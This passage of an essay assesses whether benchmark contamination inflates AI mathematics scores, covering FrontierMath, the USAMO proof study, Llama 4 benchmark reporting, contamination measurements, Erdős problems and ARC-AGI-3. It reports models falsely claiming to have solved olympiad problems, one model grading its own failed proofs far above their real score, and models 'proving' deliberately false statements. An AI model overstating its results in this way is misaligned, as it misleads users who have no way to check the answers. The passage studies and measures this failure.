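or 40%, and a perfect mathematician would score 67%. Some real cases came to light before the audit. In January 2026, Epoch found a fault in the marking of one Tier 4 problem and gave five OpenAI model versions credit for answers it had counted as wrong. Another problem had a mistake in its statement. When Epoch fixed the statement and ran the better models on it again, two of them solved it.

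The errors probably also made the models look more limited than they were. In October 2025 Epoch estimated that the models of the time would stay below 70% on Tiers 1–3 even with unlimited attempts, and it allowed for errors in at most 10% of the problems. Some of the problems that seemed too hard for the models may have been impossible to get right because of errors.

The audit also makes the held-out comparison harder to interpret. If more of the faulty Tier 4 problems were in the shared group, that group would have looked harder than it was, which could explain why OpenAI's models did worse on it.

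But the wrong answers can also be used to check for memorisation. A model that had memorised the answer key would repeat the key's mistakes and get credit for them under v1. When Epoch corrected the key, it should have lost those points, while models that had worked the problems out should have gained. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch's posts, scores went up and the rankings stayed broadly similar. If OpenAI's models had owed much of their lead to memorised answers, they should have slipped down the rankings.

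This is only modest evidence. "Broadly similar" is vague, and a model without access to the answers sometimes makes the same mistake as the problem's author. The check would also miss an advantage from training on similar problems, because such training makes a model better at finding the right answer.

### Companies without access

Rival companies' scores show that a model can do well without this access, which is a separate question from whether access inflated OpenAI's scores. In October 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set records of 29% on Tiers 1–3 and 10% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*. Google commissioned that evaluation, but Epoch ran it and kept editorial control. Google didn't have the solutions, yet its model passed o3's disputed 25.2% within ten months of the o3 broadcast. GPT-5 Pro then took the Tier 4 record by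 a single problem.

By September 2026 the best models had nearly exhausted Tier 4. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives these scores on the corrected version:

| Model | Company | Tier 4 (v2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 97.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 87.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 73.2% |

Anthropic has no access to the unpublished problems, yet both of its Fable models scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model. Of the 41 unpublished problems left in the tier, the Fable models solved 36 and Astra solved 40. A lead of four problems is too small to be strong evidence either way about the effect of access. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that Astra also set a record on the index Epoch compiles from mathematics benchmarks, so the evidence of its strength in mathematics doesn't rest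 on this result alone.

Astra missed only one problem, so it must have solved all of the held-out problems or all but one. Epoch had held out 20 of the Tier 4 problems and removed seven from the tier in June, so at least 13 held-out problems remain, unless Epoch has since given some to OpenAI. Even if Astra solved only 12 of 13, its held-out score would be 92%, so access can account for very little of its 97.6% score.

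## Has the wider charge against benchmark scores held up?

Marcus's wider charge is that benchmark scores in general overstate what models can do, and one benchmark can't settle that. A good way to check is to give models problems written after they were trained. In April 2025 Marcus thought he had the results of such a check.

### The 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad

The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) sets six very hard problems for the country's best high-school mathematicians and asks for full proofs rather than numerical answers. For *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave the 2025 problems to six reasoning models within hours of the problems' release. The models included OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-pro, DeepSeek's R1, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7.

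Each model attempted every problem four times. Four judges, all with experience of national olympiad teams or their selection rounds, marked the anonymised solutions. Two judges independently marked each problem out of seven points, using a scheme the team had prepared from solutions it had checked. The best model, R1, averaged 2.0 points out of 42, just under 5%, and o3-mini averaged 0.9. None of the nearly 150 solutions earned full marks.

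The models nevertheless consistently claimed to have solved the problems, whereas human contestants usually know when they have failed. The models were also poor at marking finished solutions. When the researchers had o3-mini do this, it gave its own solutions an average of 19.5 points, though they had earned 0.9.

In *Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated* (2025), Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, were more concerned about the false claims than the low scores. They pointed out that many professional mathematicians struggle with these problems too, but that users get no warning when a plausible proof is invalid. One AI researcher accused the study's team of faking their results and posted an o3 proof to show that the model could do better, but that proof was also invalid.

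Kevin Bryan, an economist at the University of Toronto, made the more serious objection that better prompts would get better results. Davis and Marcus accepted that prompts can help, but asked for evidence that they would help here. They added that most users are not experts in prompting, and that nobody had shown a prompt that gets a model to report when it cannot solve a problem. The study's prompt was fairly careful, since it included a warning that human judges would mark the proofs and an instruction not to skip steps. But Petrov and colleagues did not compare it with other prompts, so Bryan could have been right that better prompts would raise the scores.

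Davis and Marcus subtitled their post "What happens when you minimize the chance of data leakage?", which suggests that leakage explained the models' better results elsewhere. The study doesn't show that, because leading models were already doing well on other new competitions that the same research group had chosen for being uncontaminated. Those competitions required only a final answer, whereas the USAMO required proofs, so the study is better evidence that a model's score for finding answers is a poor predictor of how well it writes proofs.

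### Later competitions

The weakness at proofs did not last long. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in July 2025. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), by the group behind the original study, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USAMO. This time the group used a panel of models to mark the proofs, then reviewed all the solutions by hand.

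In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (also called RedNote), reported perfect scores at that year's IMO. Only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved perfect scores. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. ШІ вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) reports that companies received the problems only after the contestants had finished. Xiaohongshu said the rules banned human help during the test and that the solutions went to the IMO's organisers for marking.

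Leaked problems cannot explain these results. Training to the test might have contributed, because companies can train models on decades of olympiad problems and variations of them. But human contestants practise on old problems too, and the resulting skill at new ones is real. Within months, it was clear that the 2025 result did not show a lasting limit of language models.

The false claims of success have been harder to get rid of. For a test called BrokenArXiv, the same group took statements from the abstracts of recent research papers, altered them to make them false, and asked models to prove them. A model passes if it says the statement is false or that it cannot prove it. This is close to the test Davis and Marcus wanted. The table gives some results from May 2026.

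| Model | Final-answer competitions | USAMO 2026 | BrokenArXiv |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85.8% | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% | 4.5% |

GPT-5.4 could solve almost every problem on an olympiad paper, yet it produced supposed proofs of more than 60% of the false statements. The instruction to prove them surely encouraged this, but a researcher with a mistaken conjecture would give the same instruction. Marcus was right that a model can score highly and still have a serious reliability problem. GPT-5.5 did much better, which suggests that the problem is shrinking, but it still failed on more than a quarter of the statements.

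### Llama 4

Marcus's other prominent case that April was Llama 4, a family of models from Meta. In *Deep Learning, Deep Scandal*, he relayed a Reddit rumour that Meta had mixed benchmark test data into the models' training to improve disappointing scores. He wrote that he could not vouch for the rumour, but that two facts seemed to corroborate it: users were disappointed with the models, and Joelle Pineau, a Meta vice-president known for her work on reproducible research, had just resigned.

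Neither fact is good evidence of cheating, because a model can disappoint without it and people leave jobs for many reasons. Meta denied training on test sets.

However, Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation on a popular leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. It ranked second, but the version the public could download was later ranked 32nd. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, eventually told the *Financial Times* that the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different versions of the model for different benchmarks.

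This is selective reporting, and it can mislead even when every score is accurate and there is no contamination. Suppose one version of a model scores 80% on mathematics and 60% on coding, and another scores 60% and 80%. A company that reports the better result on each test can advertise 80% on both, although neither version achieved that and each averages 70%. LeCun's account supports Marcus's general suspicion of companies' charts, but it does not confirm the rumour he passed on.

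### Measuring contamination directly

Researchers can look for contamination by comparing models' scores on an old test with their scores on new problems of the same style and difficulty. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the company Scale AI did this for GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. Models that were more likely to reproduce the old problems' text also tended to have larger gaps, as one would expect if they had memorised some of those problems. But the best models of the time showed little or no drop.

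In 2025 Mislav Balunović and colleagues similarly compared models' results on the 2024 and 2025 exams of the AIME, a qualifying competition for the USAMO. They used human results to adjust for difficulty and found that most models scored about 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 exam than expected.

Mingqi Wu and colleagues found more direct evidence the same year, in *Reasoning or Memorization?* They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the first 60% of the text of problems from a well-known benchmark. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, but never did so for problems published after its release. A model can't match the exact wording of so many problems by chance, so they must have been in its training data.

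Contamination is therefore real, and an error of 10 or 20 points is enough to reorder a leaderboard. But it is far too small to explain the rise in scores from under 5% to 98% on successive new olympiads. However, a twin test, like ARC Prize's overfitting check, does not detect the effect of practice on similar problems.

### Problems with no known answer

Open problems offer a stronger check, provided they really are open, because there is no solution for a model to memorise. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice-president, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems, questions posed or popularised by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues them, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers, which was useful literature search but not new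 mathematics. Weil deleted his post.

Bloom later helped build a benchmark that avoids this confusion. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and that Bloom chose for their difficulty and interest. A model succeeds by proving or disproving a conjecture in Lean, a programming language for mathematics whose checker accepts only valid proofs. Each model made one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours and no internet access or human help.

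GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, or 3%. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, resolved none. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra brought its total to five. One of these disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1931. The further attempts raised the total cost from about $20,000 for the benchmark run to over $220,000.

A score of 3% on these problems, any of which would by Bloom's criterion merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human solved it, is arguably more impressive than Astra's 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4. The 3% may also understate the model's ability, since the model could find a correct argument and then run out of money translating it into Lean.

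By then AI was also solving much more famous problems. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, list OpenAI's September proof of the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar question about the flow of fluids, and the hundreds more results it released in October. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had produced with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, according to Aaronson (2026) in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the proof the day after its release.

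Claude could not have copied this proof from its training data, because nobody had published one. The mathematician Alessandro Masullo had been working on his own 940-page manuscript, but he released it only after Alpöge's announcement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the manuscript takes a different approach and is far from ready. The models must have learned many of the techniques they used from existing papers, as human mathematicians do. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that experts can take a long time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaging of old ones, but a proof can be new even if it is assembled from known techniques.

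De Toffoli and Duede object that such proofs give people no understanding. That matters for mathematics, but it is not evidence that the systems are less capable than they appear.

These successes still don't tell anyone how far to trust a model in daily use, partly because a proof checker makes an unreliable system much more useful. Suppose a system finds a correct proof in one attempt out of 20. If it makes 60 independent attempts and Lean rejects the bad ones, the probability of at least one correct proof is

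1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95,

or 95%. Someone who asks the same system a single question, with no way to check the answer, has a 5% chance of getting a correct one. Most everyday work, such as advising a client or summarising a meeting, has no equivalent of Lean.

Companies also choose which successes to announce. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that companies rarely report failures, so outsiders can't work out a success rate. This is less of a problem for the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who points out that people had named it in advance as a warning sign, so nobody can say AI merely picked a famous problem that happened to be easy for it. Even so, one success doesn't show how often similar efforts fail.

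### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, the set of small games without instructions, tests more directly whether models can handle unfamiliar tasks. The best models now score close to the maximum, at least with a scaffold that preserves their hidden reasoning between requests. The table combines scores from ARC Prize's *Results* with those reported by Faisal.

| Model | Best reported score | Standard scaffold |
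| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |

The order of the models depends on the scaffold, which is a good reason to distrust any chart that mixes scaffolds. Many news stories mixed them in September by comparing GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own coverage did too. Sol's score came from the standard scaffold, on which Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement over Sol, but of 55 points rather than 92.

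Some other models scored well on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but poorly on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81%. Claude Fable 5.2 was 12 points ahead of Inkling on ARC-AGI-2 but 95 points ahead on ARC-AGI-3, or 79 using its score with the standard scaffold. ARC-AGI-3 is meant to be harder, so a lower score doesn't by itself show that a company trained to the earlier test. But ARC-AGI-2 scores were a very poor guide to how these models would handle the games.

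The best models did make the transition, which is evidence against the strong claim that they succeed only on formats they have practised. Companies could have practised on the public games, but each game has its own rules and goal, which the model has to discover. Astra, which almost never failed at the games, did less well on messier work. OpenAI reports that it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of tasks carried out on a computer.

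### Marcus's record and his views in 2026

Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued in early 2025 that Marcus keeps publishing lists of failures that the next models overcome. In 2020 Marcus listed easy problems that GPT-2 got wrong, and GPT-3 later solved most of them. He then wrote 15 new ones for GPT-3, and GPT-4 solved most of those. In 2025 he asked ChatGPT for tables of facts about American states and Canadian provinces and found errors. Todd noted that Marcus had used the free version, and put similar questions to o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI already sold for $20 a month. o1 did not make the mistakes Marcus had found.

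Marcus's published lists might have entered the training data of later models, but leakage can't explain the 2025 result, because o1 was already on sale when he asked those questions. Todd seems right that a list of current failures is a poor guide to what models will be unable to do in a year or two, but his objection doesn't answer a complaint about what companies say their models can do today. The free version was also the one many people were using.

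Marcus has since accepted that the newest systems are a real advance. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called the model "pretty impressive" and its ARC-AGI result "great". He felt vindicated that it had built symbolic models of the games, an approach he had advocated for years. But he thought the key question was how robust this ability was, and he expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He also hoped to see Astra try the ten tasks in his late 2024 bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. He had committed to these tasks years in advance, unlike those on his earlier lists, and as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of them.

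In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026), Marcus raised much the same questions about OpenAI's October results as he had about FrontierMath. OpenAI had not disclosed the failure rate, the training or the use of data augmentation. He wrote that the system might therefore be a step towards AGI, or a clever use of Lean and synthetic data with "no generality whatsoever". He fairly described what outsiders didn't know, and FrontierMath Erdős shows how useful a published failure rate can be.

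Marcus called the proof of the Riemann hypothesis "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026). But he stressed that Alpöge had guided Claude for months, and that the work depended on Lean and its library of more than two million lines of formalised mathematics. Few other fields have comparable tools. He also said the proof was 250,000 pages long, but Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later called this figure a joke and that the real length is about 60,000 pages.

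Marcus is right about the human guidance, though Astra resolved its Erdős problems without any. He is less convincing when he compares the result to Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997 and led to little else. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude is a general model that people also use to write software and documents. His argument about verification is stronger. He says he predicted in 2024 that methods relying on it would help mathematics more than other fields, and the successes of 2026 fit that prediction well.
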